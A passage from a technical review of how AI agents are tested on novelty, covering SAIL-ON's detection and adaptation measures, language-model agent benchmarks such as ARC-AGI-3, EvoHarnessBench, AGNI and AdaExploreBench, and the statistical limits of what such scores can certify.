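The feature test's false alarms vary with the home, not with the novelty. They spoiled 9% to 14% of trials in the three tests that used the first two of the study's four homes, and 63% to 88% in the five that used the other two. This is expected, because a false alarm happens before the novelty arrives. A false-positive share listed under a novelty's name therefore reflects the agent and the unchanged data.

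### Does performance depend on detection?

The organisers' main lesson is that an agent's performance after a novelty does not directly depend on detecting it accurately. At first sight, the published results support this. In the Angry Birds competition, the rank correlation between an agent's detection score and its points was only 0.2. OTACON's accuracy was above normal on the three novelties it detected least and below normal on two of those it detected most.

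However, the severity of the novelty confounds these comparisons. Severe novelties are easier to detect but harder to recover from, which would hide a benefit from detection. Comparing different agents has a similar problem, because a strong player that misses a novelty can outscore a weak player that detects it. A better test would use one agent and one harmful novelty, and compare the trials in which the agent noticed the novelty with those in which it did not.

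Gamage and colleagues compared whether human players noticed a novelty with whether they adapted to it. They found that adapting was independent of noticing for only one of the 40 combinations of novelty and task type, a stronger updraught in the simplest kind of task, where a slight change of aim was enough. For some other combinations, players who took longer to notice also tended to pass fewer tasks. The volunteers noticed nearly every novelty, so the comparison between those who did and did not notice rests on few misses.

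The smart-home study also suggests that detection mattered there. Holder and colleagues compared OTACON, which received labels only after it declared a novelty, with an idealised learner that received correct labels from the start and retrained every day. OTACON matched this learner on most novelties but fell short on the disabled sensors, the cold weather and the faster days, which were three of the four novelties it detected least often. In trials where it declared nothing, it had no new labels to learn from.

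The lesson seems right about rankings, since good detectors are not reliably good performers. It is weaker as advice to developers, because an agent that must notice a harmful change before learning from it will do worse if it misses the change. The organisers describe a trade-off in which agents divide limited resources between looking for novelty and performing well under it.

### Robust agents

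The organisers also found that some agents were robust to a novelty without adapting to it. A study can show robustness only with a novelty that hurts other agents, since any agent looks robust to a harmless one. OTACON's steady accuracy with extra sensors doesn't show robustness, because the baseline didn't get worse either.

The best published case of an agent playing well despite missing most novelties comes from Monopoly. On the medium representation novelties, the Arizona State and Tufts agent won 78% of games, about its normal level, while correctly detecting only 32% of the novelties. No other team won more than 51%, although one had won 64% in normal play. It is less certain that the Arizona State and Tufts agent was robust in the organisers' sense, because an agent that reads the new board from the game state has adapted in a way, even if it never declares a novelty.

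In NovPhy, the offline DQN agent passed 27% of its last tasks after the storm, while the version that adapted with NAPPING passed 21%. With a second network, the rates were 29% and 20%. The agents may have done slightly better without adapting, but results varied so much between the five kinds of task that the difference could be noise.

### Acting and watching

The organisers found that describing a novelty did little to help agents adapt to it. They also concluded that interactive and perceptual domains are fundamentally different. Agents in games can experiment, while agents that label sensor data or images depend on someone supplying correct labels.

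The human results in NovPhy fit the first half of this claim. Players took 1.12 to 1.19 tasks on average to notice the three novelties that are invisible until something moves through or touches them, and 1.00 to 1.05 for the other five. They had to act to detect the invisible novelties, and one attempt was usually enough. OTACON's shortfall against the idealised learner fits the second half.

Naive Adapt, a NovPhy agent, behaves like Pig Shooter until the novelty appears, then tries different combinations of target, trajectory and timing until one works, and reuses it. It passed 18% of its last 20 tasks on average, compared with 1% for Pig Shooter. Most of this gain probably didn't come from adapting to novelty. The largest difference, 61% against 2%, came when only an object's colour changed, which suggests that searching helped with tasks Pig Shooter was bad at even without the novelty.

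None of these studies isolates the effect of being able to act, because a smart home differs from Angry Birds in almost every other way too. Evaluators could test this effect within one domain by recording the levels that an exploring agent plays after a novelty and showing the recording to a second copy of the agent, so that both copies see the same evidence. If the second copy then adapted just as well when it played, the advantage of interactive domains would come from the feedback they provide, and if it did worse, from the agent's freedom to choose what to try.

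## Unfamiliar tasks and mid-run changes in tests of language-model agents

The agents in SAIL-ON were specialists, and their developers knew the agents would have to report changes. Agents that run on large language models can attempt almost any task described to them, but they don't normally report novelty. When researchers test these agents on "novelty", they use the word for both unfamiliar tasks and changes partway through a run.

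Some tests give the agent an unfamiliar task from the start, while in others the evaluators change a familiar task mid-run without notice. Detection delay and recovery are defined only for the second kind. When the task is unfamiliar from the start, the agent has no normal performance against which to measure a drop or recovery, and an agent that declares the task new on its first move is always correct.

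### ARC-AGI-3 and unfamiliar tasks

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out even the goal. The screen is a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, and the player has at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Each game has several levels, and the first is an easy tutorial.

As the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) explains in *ARC-AGI-3*, the score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number a person takes on first meeting the game. If $h$ is the human count for a level and $a$ is the agent's, the level score is

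$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ (h/a)^2\right)$$

An agent that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 scores $(10/100)^2$, or 1%. Squaring the ratio penalizes agents that try everything more heavily than a plain ratio would, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25% instead of 50%. The human count comes from the upper-median player among those who finished the level, for example the third-best of five.

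In the foundation's paper, the square is outside the bracket, which would allow a score of 132%. *VISTA* (2026), which uses the official scoring software, gives the version above. That version is consistent with the foundation's statement that a level score can't exceed 115%.

The 1% example can't occur on the official leaderboard, because the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions. The lowest score for a finished level is therefore $(1/5)^2$, or 4%, and an agent that needs more actions scores zero on that level.

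Later levels count for more. In a five-level game the weights are 1 to 5, so an agent that finishes only the first level, at human speed, scores 1/15, or 6.7%. In the foundation's revised results, published in April 2026, the best model scored 0.50% over 55 private games, equivalent to finishing the first level of about four games at human speed and nothing else.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, under slightly different scoring rules, the best score was 0.37% (The Decoder, *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*). Scores then rose quickly. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on another (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra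 on ARC-AGI-3*).

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and controls what it can see, remember and use. In the standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it chose to carry forward. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress older parts of the conversation. The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", and 62.7% in the standard harness with reasoning at its maximum.

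GPT-5.6 Sol showed the same effect in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 7.8% in the official harness and 38.3% in OpenAI's, and explains that the first is low because the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action. Many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and so mixed two different tests, as TNW admitted of its own coverage in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

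In the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Each count includes both the actions used to learn the rules and those used to carry out a plan. The foundation separates the two for people by comparing their first attempts with the shortest known solution. Subtracting the length of that solution from an agent's count would similarly estimate how many actions the agent used to learn the rules.

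Scores like these are good evidence that a model can learn the rules of a new game quickly. They provide little evidence about whether it would notice if the rules changed on level 4, because it would then have to doubt something it had already learned.

### EvoHarnessBench and growing equipment

An agent's harness often changes after deployment, as developers add tools and other resources. Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHarnessBench*, tested how agents cope when three kinds of equipment grow:

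- tools, which are functions the agent can call, such as one that looks up a customer
- skills, which are written procedures the agent can consult
- specialist agents, to which a lead agent delegates work

The researchers took 802 tasks from two existing benchmarks, one of office work in business software and one of varied professional tasks. They ranked the tools by how many tasks need them and released them in three to six stages, starting with the most widely needed. In the email tasks, for example, the agent starts with 12 tools and ends with 64, although a task needs fewer than six on average. They added each task at the first stage where all the tools it needs are available.

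To measure lost competence, they use backward transfer (BWT):

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i<T} n_i\,(\text{last}_i - \text{first}_i)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of tasks that entered at stage $i$, $\text{first}_i$ is the agent's pass rate on them at that stage, and $\text{last}_i$ is its pass rate on the same tasks at the final stage, $T$. $N$ is the number of tasks that entered before the final stage. Suppose 30 tasks entered at stage 1 and 10 at stage 2, and the agent's pass rate fell from 40% to 30% on the first group but rose from 20% to 30% on the second. BWT is then (30 × −10 + 10 × 10)/40, or −5 percentage points.

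Ke and colleagues call these losses "harness-induced forgetting". "Forgetting" is a little misleading, because in this part of the test they start a fresh copy of the agent at every stage, so it has nothing to forget. The model is the same and the old tools still work. An agent that ignored every addition would lose nothing, so a negative BWT measures how much the extra options distract it.

The largest loss in the paper's summary is 34.7%, for specialist agents, compared with 5.3% for tools and 4.0% for skills. The paper's opening figure shows larger drops of 46.4%, 12.1% and 13.8%, which is hard to reconcile with the summary's figures being the maximum. The 34.7% must be a share of the agent's earlier pass rate rather than percentage points, because the agent passed only about 5% of the tasks in that setting. With 63 or 104 test tasks (the paper gives both numbers), 5% is three to five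 tasks, so losing a third of them means losing one or two.

The results on the office tasks rest on larger numbers. An agent with the full catalogue of tools passed 30.2% of tasks, compared with 26.0% when it received only the tools each task required. The extra tools therefore did not reduce overall accuracy, but the agent used 2.8 times as many tokens. In the tests with specialist agents, when the lead agent failed tasks it had previously solved, it was mostly because it no longer called specialists it had used successfully before.

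In a second mode, the agent keeps memories, instructions or other material from earlier stages. The best memory method raised the pass rate on the office tool tasks from 30.2% to 38.6%, but most methods brought no gain on the other benchmark. Keeping old abilities sometimes conflicted with learning new ones. With growing skills, one method improved performance on old tasks by 14.9%, while its adaptation lowered performance on new ones by 4.0%.

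EvoHarnessBench gives the agent the new list of equipment, so the change is not hidden. It measures how well the agent's performance holds up after the change, and the agent raises no alarm that could be scored as early, late or false.

### Broken assumptions in terminal tasks

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to SAIL-ON's definition of novelty. It tests agents that work by typing commands in a computer terminal. For example, an agent might assume it can save its results in a certain folder. The researchers make that folder read-only but leave the instructions and the pass criterion unchanged, so the agent has to find the problem and get around it.

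Their software, AGNI, produces such changes automatically. It uses OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to study successful solutions, identify an assumption they depend on and break it. AGNI keeps a changed task only if the original reference solution now fails, an adapted one succeeds, and GPT-5.5 solves the changed task in at least one of several attempts.

Each agent attempts the original task, the changed task and a disclosed version whose instructions state the change but not how to respond to it, and the researchers compare the three pass rates. If an agent passes 80% of original tasks, 50% of changed ones and 70% of disclosed ones, its adaptation gap is 30 points, and disclosure recovers 20 of them, or 67%. AGNI's disclosure reveals exactly what changed, so it removes the need for characterisation as well as detection, whereas SAIL-ON's given-detection runs revealed only when novelty began.

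In the easiest of three test sets, seven models passed an average of 84% of the original tasks and 53% of the changed ones. In the hardest, the averages were 56% and 40%. Comparing drops in percentage points can be misleading when models start from different levels. In the hardest set, DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell 12 points, from 66% to 54%, and Mistral-Large-3 fell 14, from 21% to 7%. The drops are similar, but DeepSeek kept 82% of its normal performance and Mistral only 33%. This ratio is NRP calculated with the agent's own normal performance instead of the baseline's.

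Telling the agents about the change closed a substantial part of the performance gap. The agents' records suggest that they often saw evidence of the change but did not work out its cause, and the weaker ones repeated failed approaches and gave up early. An explanation of the change would have helped these agents more than an alert that something had changed.

The researchers chose the test tasks partly by how much the change hurt a weak model, so the average gap reflects their selection as well as the agents' abilities. AGNI also discarded every changed task that GPT-5.5 never solved. GPT-5.5 was one of the seven models tested, so this probably inflates its score.

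The folder is already read-only when the run begins, so the agent never sees it working normally. The agent's assumption that it can write to the folder comes from the model's training. Because the folder does not change during the run, delay as SAIL-ON defines it is undefined. Evaluators could still count the commands between the first error caused by the read-only setting and the agent's first suitable response.

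### Rules that change partway

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) changes the rules during a run. The agent makes decisions in an invented setting, such as a hospital or a factory, by choosing among four actions that range from mildest to strongest. A hidden rule determines which action suits each case, based on a few relevant factors mixed in with several irrelevant ones. Before each batch of cases, the agent can run as many experiments, or probes, as it likes on cases it designs.

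The rule changes at an unannounced point. One relevant factor is replaced by another, and the effect of a second factor reverses. The agent doesn't know whether or when this will happen, and must infer the change from its probes or its falling scores.

The main measure is calibrated accuracy, which gives partial credit for nearly right choices and is 0% for random choices and 100% for perfect ones. Of the eight models, Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash scored highest at 67%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol at 62%, while Llama-3.1-8B scored lowest at 8%. Accuracy averaged 6.2 points higher in control runs without a rule change. Letting agents look back at the cases they had already decided raised accuracy by 9.4 points, so gathering evidence was at least as hard for them as coping with the change.

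Wang and colleagues also score characterisation, which SAIL-ON's program-wide measures left out. Just before the change and at the end of the run, they ask the agent to describe the rule, then delete each exchange so that it doesn't influence later decisions. They list the differences between the two descriptions and compare them with the actual changes to the rule using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If the rule changed in two ways and the agent's descriptions differ in three ways, only one of them correct, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4.

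Models that identified the change better also scored better overall, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across the eight. In SAIL-ON, by contrast, characterisation did little for performance. The correlation does not show that identifying the change helps, because a model that is good at learning rules will do well on both measures either way. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6 Sol had similar recognition scores, 45% and 48%, but removing the rule change raised DeepSeek's accuracy by 14.7 points and barely affected Sol's.

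Agents never have to report a change, so the benchmark has no false-alarm share or detection delay. It does count how often an agent repeats an old probe after the change, which may be a sign that the agent suspects something has changed. The calibrated accuracy covers the whole run, including the part before the change, so it doesn't measure recovery. Evaluators could calculate a recovery score from the batch-by-batch performance data, though.

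| Test | When the change comes | False alarms | Delay | Performance after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | No change | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| EvoHarnessBench | Between stages | None | None | Pass rate on old and new tasks |
| AGNI | Before the run | None | None | Pass rate, compared with original and disclosed tasks |
| AdaExploreBench | During the run | None | None | Included in accuracy for the whole run |

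*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) includes explicit change detection among its 129 tasks in interactive grid worlds, and reports gaps between five AI models and 517 people across all the tasks together. Agents presumably know to look for a change in the change-detection tasks, because spotting it is the task. Wang and colleagues also list AdaPlanBench, which reveals constraints on a plan gradually, and PlanBench-XL, which has unreliable tools. By their account, neither evaluates agents during the run, so neither can measure how fast an agent recovers.

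### What a SAIL-ON trial would need

Suppose an agent handles refunds for a shop. After 40 ordinary requests, the payment tool starts reading amounts in cents instead of euros, and continues for the next 100 requests. The agent can detect the change by checking the tool's confirmations. To score this as a SAIL-ON trial, evaluators would have to add three things to the tests above.

After every request, the agent must report how likely it thinks it is that something has changed. But being asked this 140 times would itself lead any model to expect a change. Evaluators could copy the agent's state after each request, ask the copy, and then discard it, so that the working agent never sees the question. This extends Wang and colleagues' method of deleting their questions from the record.

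Tests also need control runs without a change, because a model asked about changes may be inclined to say yes. Suppose an agent raises an alarm at some point after request 40 in 85 of 100 changed runs and in 45 of 100 unchanged runs. Nearly half of the changed runs would probably have had an alarm even without the change, so the 85 alone would overstate how well the agent detects changes. AdaExploreBench already has unchanged runs, but agents describe the rule only once in them, at the end. A second description partway through would show how often agents report a change that never happened.

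A baseline agent that can't adapt is the hardest to supply. Freezing the model's parameters isn't enough, because a language model also learns from what it reads during a run. A recorded script of the old solution can't adapt, but AGNI keeps only changes that make that solution fail. The script would therefore score zero on every task, and PTI can't rank agents against a baseline of zero.

A better choice is a copy of the same agent that loses its memory after every request. The copy can still correct a mistake within one request, but it has to rediscover the change each time. If both agents handled 90% of requests before the change, and afterwards the normal agent handled 80% and the copy 50%, NRP would be 80/90 = 0.89 and PTI 80/130 = 0.62. EvoHarnessBench makes a similar comparison between fresh and remembering agents. On the office tool tasks, their pass rates were 30.2% and 38.6%, respectively,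 which corresponds to a PTI of 0.56.

Evaluators also have to fix what the agent remembers between requests and publish that setting. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much this matters. An agent that has lost the first 40 confirmations cannot compare new ones with them. Cost may limit the number of trials. Astra's run in the standard harness cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game. At that price per trial, the 900 trials per agent in the Angry Birds experiment would cost about $430,000.

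### Changes the model may already know

SAIL-ON kept its novelties secret from the agents' developers. Secrecy is less effective in tests of language models, because their training text may already describe the change. A model trained on a lot of text about Monopoly has probably seen dozens of house rules, and a rule that is new to an agent built only for Monopoly may be one of them.

The ARC Prize Foundation found signs of such exposure in its older puzzles, which use numbers to stand for colours. The test instructions didn't say which number meant which colour, but Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colours in its reasoning. The foundation concludes that the puzzles were well represented in the model's training data. It also describes how a developer could make the test puzzles familiar to a model without a leak, by generating and solving millions of similar ones.

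For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation therefore designed the private games to differ from the public ones. It also compares the games with each other. If one program can solve two games and is at least 50% shorter than two separate programs, the games are probably too similar.

Training on similar puzzles may explain part of Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public, so the company could have trained it on similar games, though there is no proof that it did. Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. It stated the hidden rules of one puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way.

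Knowledge can also come from the harness. With a harness that researchers at Duke University had built around a few public games, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game and 0.0% on another. Without it, the model scored 0.0% on both.

Prior knowledge weakens a test of mid-run change less than a test of unfamiliar tasks. The training data of every model in the terminal tests surely covered read-only folders, but an agent can't tell from that knowledge alone that a particular folder has become read-only. It still has to notice the error and connect it to the cause, and many agents failed to. A familiar change can therefore test detection, but it can't show that the agent worked out a new response, since the agent may have recalled a standard one.

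AdaExploreBench limits recall by drawing the relevant factors separately for each run, so a model can't have memorised the answer. But it explains the four possible families of rule in advance, and the mid-run change always stays within one family, so the agent only has to identify the current rule from known kinds. The settings are also realistic, so a model may guess from general knowledge that, say, a higher temperature calls for stronger action.

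Before the trials, evaluators could estimate how much a model already knows by asking a separate copy to list ways the task might change. They could then score listed and unlisted changes separately. During a long run, the agent might still fail to consider the listed changes and act as if none of them would happen, even though the model can name them when asked.

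## What the scores can and cannot certify

People test agents on novelties mainly to learn how they will cope with changes that nobody has tested. High scores invite the inference that because an agent did well on these novelties, it will cope with others. That inference needs four premises:

1. The agent's scores on the tested novelties were not luck.
2. The tested novelties are like the ones the agent will meet in use.
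3. Changes in use arrive the way they do in a trial.
4. An agent with a good average rarely fails badly or does harm.

Evaluators can rule out luck by running enough trials. The other premises need support from outside the scores.

### Conclusions that hold without the inference

A reproducible failure refutes the claim that an agent copes with every novelty, no matter how the evaluators chose the novelty. But evaluators need to check that the task was still possible, because no agent can cope with a novelty that makes it unwinnable. In NovPhy, the Angry Birds testbed, every agent failed under inverted gravity, but volunteers coped well, which showed that the task could still be done.

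Evaluators can also compare agents that faced the same trials. Suppose agents X and Y face 90 trials of one novelty, and X alone detects the change in 20 of them while Y alone detects it in 5. A sign test puts the chance of a split at least this uneven between equally good agents at about 0.4%, so X is almost certainly better at detecting this novelty. Showing that X is better at detecting novelty in general requires comparing the agents across many novelties, and even if X beat Y on seven of eight, the same test would give about 7%.

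The scores also limit how often an agent can raise false alarms in the unchanged domain, which evaluators can run as often as they like. Suppose an agent goes through 30 trials without a false alarm. If its true false-positive share is $p$, the chance of 30 clean trials is $(1-p)^{30}$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest share that the result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} = 9.5\%$$

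If each trial had 40 unchanged instances, the agent went through 1,200 in total. Using 1,200 instances in place of 30 trials gives a limit of 0.25% per instance. This assumes that a false alarm is equally likely on every instance, which seemed untrue of one Angry Birds agent whose alarms came early in its trials. The limit per trial doesn't need that assumption.

A limit of 0.25% is too loose for most uses. The earlier example of rare changes required a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% per instance. Showing that an agent meets this standard would take about 30,000 unchanged instances without an alarm, or 750 trials of 40 instances each. These trials need no novelties, so they may be easy to run in a simulator. The result would apply only to the simulator's normal conditions, which may be less noisy than real ones.

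### Many trials, few novelties

Repeating a trial makes the score for that novelty more precise but adds no information about other novelties. OTACON, the smart-home agent, correctly detected the change in 59% of its 720 trials. If those were 720 independent results, the 95% confidence interval would be 56% to 63%. But the trials covered only eight novelties, and OTACON's detection rate on them ranged from 17% to 94%. An interval calculated from the eight rates runs from about 30% to 89%, and even that is rough because eight is a small sample. The narrow interval is appropriate for predicting a repeat of the same test, while the wide one is needed to estimate OTACON's average over all the novelties that the evaluators might have chosen.

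OTACON's accuracy after the change was at least 92% of the baseline's normal level on all eight novelties, so it would have passed every time if the evaluators had set a pass mark of 90% in advance. But by the formula used for false alarms, with 8 in place of 30, OTACON could still fail on up to 31% of the novelties in the population from which the eight came. Only four of the eight hurt the baseline, so for harmful novelties the limit is 53%.

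| Novelties passed, with no failures | Share of failures still possible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 18 | 15% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Pinto and colleagues' Angry Birds experiment, with 18 novelties, is among the larger ones, but an agent that passed all 18 could still fail on up to 15% of the population. A single failure raises this limit a great deal. An agent that passed seven novelties out of eight could fail on up to 47% of the population.

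Counting the smart home's three difficulty levels separately would give 24 novelties and a limit of about 12%. That limit would be too low, because the levels of one novelty are versions of the same change, and an agent that copes with one is more likely to cope with the others. Claims about generality are also based on few cases. SAIL-ON's agents had to work in three domains and a military one, so an agent that succeeded in all four could still fail in up to 53% of domains like them.

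### No list to draw from

These limits assume that evaluators drew the novelties at random from the population that matters to users. They did not, and probably could not have. USC Viterbi's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty* (2020), an article on the Monopoly test environment, describes "infinitely many ways to introduce novelty" into the game. Evaluators could add dice, offer players a choice of paths, change the objective or reward teamwork.

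Drawing novelties at random would require a probability for each one, and nobody knows how likely it is that a board game will start to reward teamwork. The infinite number of possibilities is not itself the obstacle, since a computer can draw a random number from an infinite range. Economists call this lack of known probabilities Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk, where the probabilities are known. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, argue that machine learning has largely overlooked robustness to unknown kinds of future events. In the conference talk *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich (2024) makes a related point by listing unknown failure modes among the contents of an open world, along with new categories and behaviours.

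A novelty generator defines a probability distribution over the novelties it can produce. Suppose it picks a random property and multiplies its rent by a random factor. If evaluators draw 59 novelties from it and an agent passes them all, the agent will probably fail on no more than 5% of the generator's output. This conclusion applies only to changed rents, not to changed dice or anything else the generator cannot produce.

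Success on varied novelties is some evidence that an agent will cope with novelties beyond the test. Under SAIL-ON's eight types, evaluators must spread their novelties over objects, opponents, rules and events, and an agent that copes with all of these is more likely to cope with other novelties than one that copes with eight kinds of rent change. But this is a judgement about variety, without a confidence level.

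*What Do You Mean by "Open World"?* (Xu, 2024) distinguishes fully open worlds from partially open ones. Xu considers a fully open world essential for evaluating intelligence, while a partially open one risks shifting attention to skills for particular problems. SAIL-ON's agent teams knew the domains, the types of novelty and the form of the trial, so its worlds were only partially open. Xu still considers partially open and closed worlds useful for research if researchers examine the assumptions of the systems they test.

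### The case for hidden novelties

Supporters of SAIL-ON's methods can make a strong case that its results are much better evidence than those from the usual alternative, in which researchers test an agent on novelties they invented themselves. Suppose a team tries its agent on 20 novelties of its own, sees it fail on 12, and publishes only the eight it passed. The formula would still give a limit of 31%, although the agent failed on 60% of the novelties. SAIL-ON prevents this by having people with no stake in the agent choose the novelties.

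Hiding the test novelties from developers also guards against unintentional bias. Mayank Kejriwal, the University of Southern California researcher whose team built the Monopoly environment, calls this bias benchmark overfitting. He told Cohen (2024), in *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?*, that developers who know a benchmark build its assumptions into their systems whether they realise it or not. In the article's example, an autonomous car that can handle a squirrel meets a chicken on a city street. If the developers know about the chicken, they can prepare for it, and the test no longer measures how the car handles surprise.

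Kejriwal compares hidden novelties to the blind evaluations used in clinical trials, and in The Conversation he calls tests that the designers could not have foreseen the "gold standard". The comparison holds for blinding but not for sampling. A drug trial's eligibility rules describe the patients to whom its result applies, but there are no comparable rules describing the surprises to which a novelty score applies.

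Hidden novelties are limited to changes that evaluators can think of and their simulator can represent. The agents' developers may not foresee a particular change, but they can prepare for its type, as they did when SAIL-ON's simulation teams shared a few example novelties. Hiding the choice of novelties therefore removes one source of bias but does not increase their number or range.

Secrecy also makes results harder for peer reviewers to verify. Holder and colleagues acknowledge this problem but consider the separation essential for building open-world agents. Verification matters because mistakes in published evaluations are common. Several papers in this field contain formulas that don't match their own results, and readers could find the errors only because the papers gave enough detail.

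If evaluators publish the novelties, the agents' estimates and the scoring code after a test, reviewers can recalculate every score. They cannot repeat the blind test, however, because the published novelties are no longer hidden from later agents. A program that combines blind testing with full publication therefore has to keep making new novelties. A sealed set held by an independent body would last longer, but developers would learn a little about its contents each time they saw their scores on it.

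Kejriwal thinks DARPA's practices are still neither widespread nor stringent enough. He wants conferences, reviewers and funding agencies such as the US National Science Foundation to require that different teams build and test a system. Such a rule would probably help small studies, where one team often does both, more than programs on SAIL-ON's scale.

### One abrupt change, then a reset

Even if SAIL-ON's novelties were representative, the way they arrive might not be. Each trial contains one sudden, lasting change, whereas real changes may build up slowly, go away again or overlap. DARPA partly anticipated this in its 2019 solicitation, where it wrote that its first classification of novelties might have missed how often novel situations occur and whether a change is local or global. The final eight types include neither factor.

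The trial format rewards habits that would be harmful in use. Agents know that at most one change happens per trial, so an agent loses nothing by leaving its alarm on once it has raised it. Suppose a deployed agent also leaves its alarm on and has a 0.25% chance of a false alarm on each instance, the rate that 30 clean trials could not rule out. After 277 instances, there is an even chance that its alarm is permanently on, leaving it unable to report a real change.

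Agents may also abruptly lose old skills when they learn something new. Holder and colleagues describe this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, as a significant obstacle for open-world AI. SAIL-ON's trials can't detect it because the old conditions never return. For example, if a supplier's faulty sensors are replaced after a month, an agent that has retrained on the faulty readings may perform badly on the good ones.

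Evaluators could test whether adapting to a novelty makes an agent worse under the original conditions by restoring those conditions for the last part of a trial. For example, a trial might have 40 normal games, 100 novel ones and another 40 normal ones. If the agent won 80% of the first 40 games and 65% of the last 40, adapting to the novelty would have lowered its win rate under normal conditions by 15 percentage points. The same trial would show whether the agent notices that the novelty has ended.

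Because evaluators reset the agent between trials, the scores also do not measure how earlier events affect later performance. A deployed agent is not reset, so if it raises a false alarm and retrains on too little data, it faces the next novelty in worse condition than the copy the evaluators tested.

### What an average leaves out

Most of the scores are averages, and an average depends on the mix of cases as well as on the agent. In *Not a Number*, a 2022 paper on evaluation methods, Burnell, Burden and colleagues imagine an agent that finds its way to a reward in 50 of 100 trials. If the testers add 1,000 trials with the reward directly in front of the agent, and it passes them all, its success rate rises to 95% even though its ability to navigate has not changed. Adding mild novelties to a novelty test would raise an agent's average NRP in the same way.

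Averages also combine failures that have different consequences. Burnell and colleagues describe two self-driving cars with similar success rates. One drives almost perfectly in good visibility but struggles on winding roads in heavy fog. The other copes fairly well with any weather but occasionally crashes for no apparent reason. An operator can keep the first car off the road in fog, but no similar precaution would make the second one safe.

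The NovPhy results have a similar pattern. The agent with the NAPPING adaptation method passed an average of 44% of its last tasks across the eight novelties, but its pass rate was 79% when only the colours changed and 0% when the slingshot moved to the other side.

Burnell and colleagues propose sorting test cases by features that should affect difficulty, then plotting success for each combination. They tried this on 68 agents from a competition to fetch rewards in a simulated arena, sorting the tasks by the reward's size and distance. Two agents had similar overall success rates, but one succeeded and failed with little pattern, while the other did well whenever the reward was large and close. The second agent would be easier to use safely, because its users would know when to rely on it.

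Novelties could be grouped by features such as the size of the change and whether the agent can see it before acting. Reporting a score for each group would improve on a single average, but evaluators would need to know which features matter, and SAIL-ON's organisers found no clear set. Groups based on known features would also leave out novelties that differ in some other way.

The severity of a failure matters as well as its frequency. *When and How Severely* (2026), a study of AI driving systems, sorts errors into six bands of severity. It notes that two kinds of disturbance can cause the same average error in a car's planned path but carry different risks, because one causes mostly mild errors and the other mostly severe ones. It proposes separate limits for each driving scenario and a cap on the share of severe errors. In its results, a single limit on sensor noise for all conditions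 was overly conservative in four of the six scenarios.

### Harm before the alarm goes off

None of SAIL-ON's eight program-wide measures scores how safely an agent behaves between the change and its detection. Overall NRP and PTI include the instances before detection, but they count a harmless failure and a disastrous one equally if the task score does.

Suppose a robot fills prescriptions, and a supplier changes the strength of its pills. Before the change, the baseline fills 80% of orders without help. After the change, robot X fills 60% of orders correctly and 40% with the wrong dose. Robot Y fills 50% correctly and passes the other half to a pharmacist. If the task score is the share of orders the robot fills correctly, X has an NRP of 0.75 and Y has an NRP of 0.63, so X ranks higher even though its wrong doses make it more dangerous.

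Kejriwal's team had something like Y's behaviour in mind. In The Conversation, Kejriwal describes research into when a novelty would be impossibly difficult for an AI, and says the AI should then recognise this and call a human operator. SAIL-ON's military scenario comes closest to rewarding such caution, giving half marks for a justified abort. The program-wide measures credit it only if the domain's own task score does.

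Subtracting points for harm would make some scores negative, which NRP and PTI can't handle, so it would be better to report harm separately. Evaluators could count the harmful actions in each trial from the switch until the agent declares novelty, or until the trial ends if it never does. They should include the missed trials, which FN-CDT leaves out, because agents go on doing harm longest in those trials. They should also publish the count for the worst trial alongside the average, since users may be able to tolerate many small losses but not a single large one.

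### Robust or antifragile

Some researchers think the aim should be higher than performing well after one change. Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, distinguish three forms of open-world learning. According to Cohen, a weak system can detect unexpected events, a semi-strong one can characterise them, and a strong one can adapt to them in real time.

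SAIL-ON's measures match only the two ends of this scale. CDT and the false-positive share test weak open-world learning, and NRP and PTI are meant to test the strong form. The scale implies that each ability builds on the one before, but SAIL-ON's organisers found little sign that it does. An agent that performs well after a novelty may therefore simply be robust and have none of the three abilities.

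Kejriwal and colleagues argue that a fully developed system should be antifragile, not just robust. An antifragile system withstands adverse events, adapts to them quickly and becomes better at handling them. Their example is the immune system. The writer Nassim Taleb introduced the term for things that gain from shocks, whereas resilient things stay the same.

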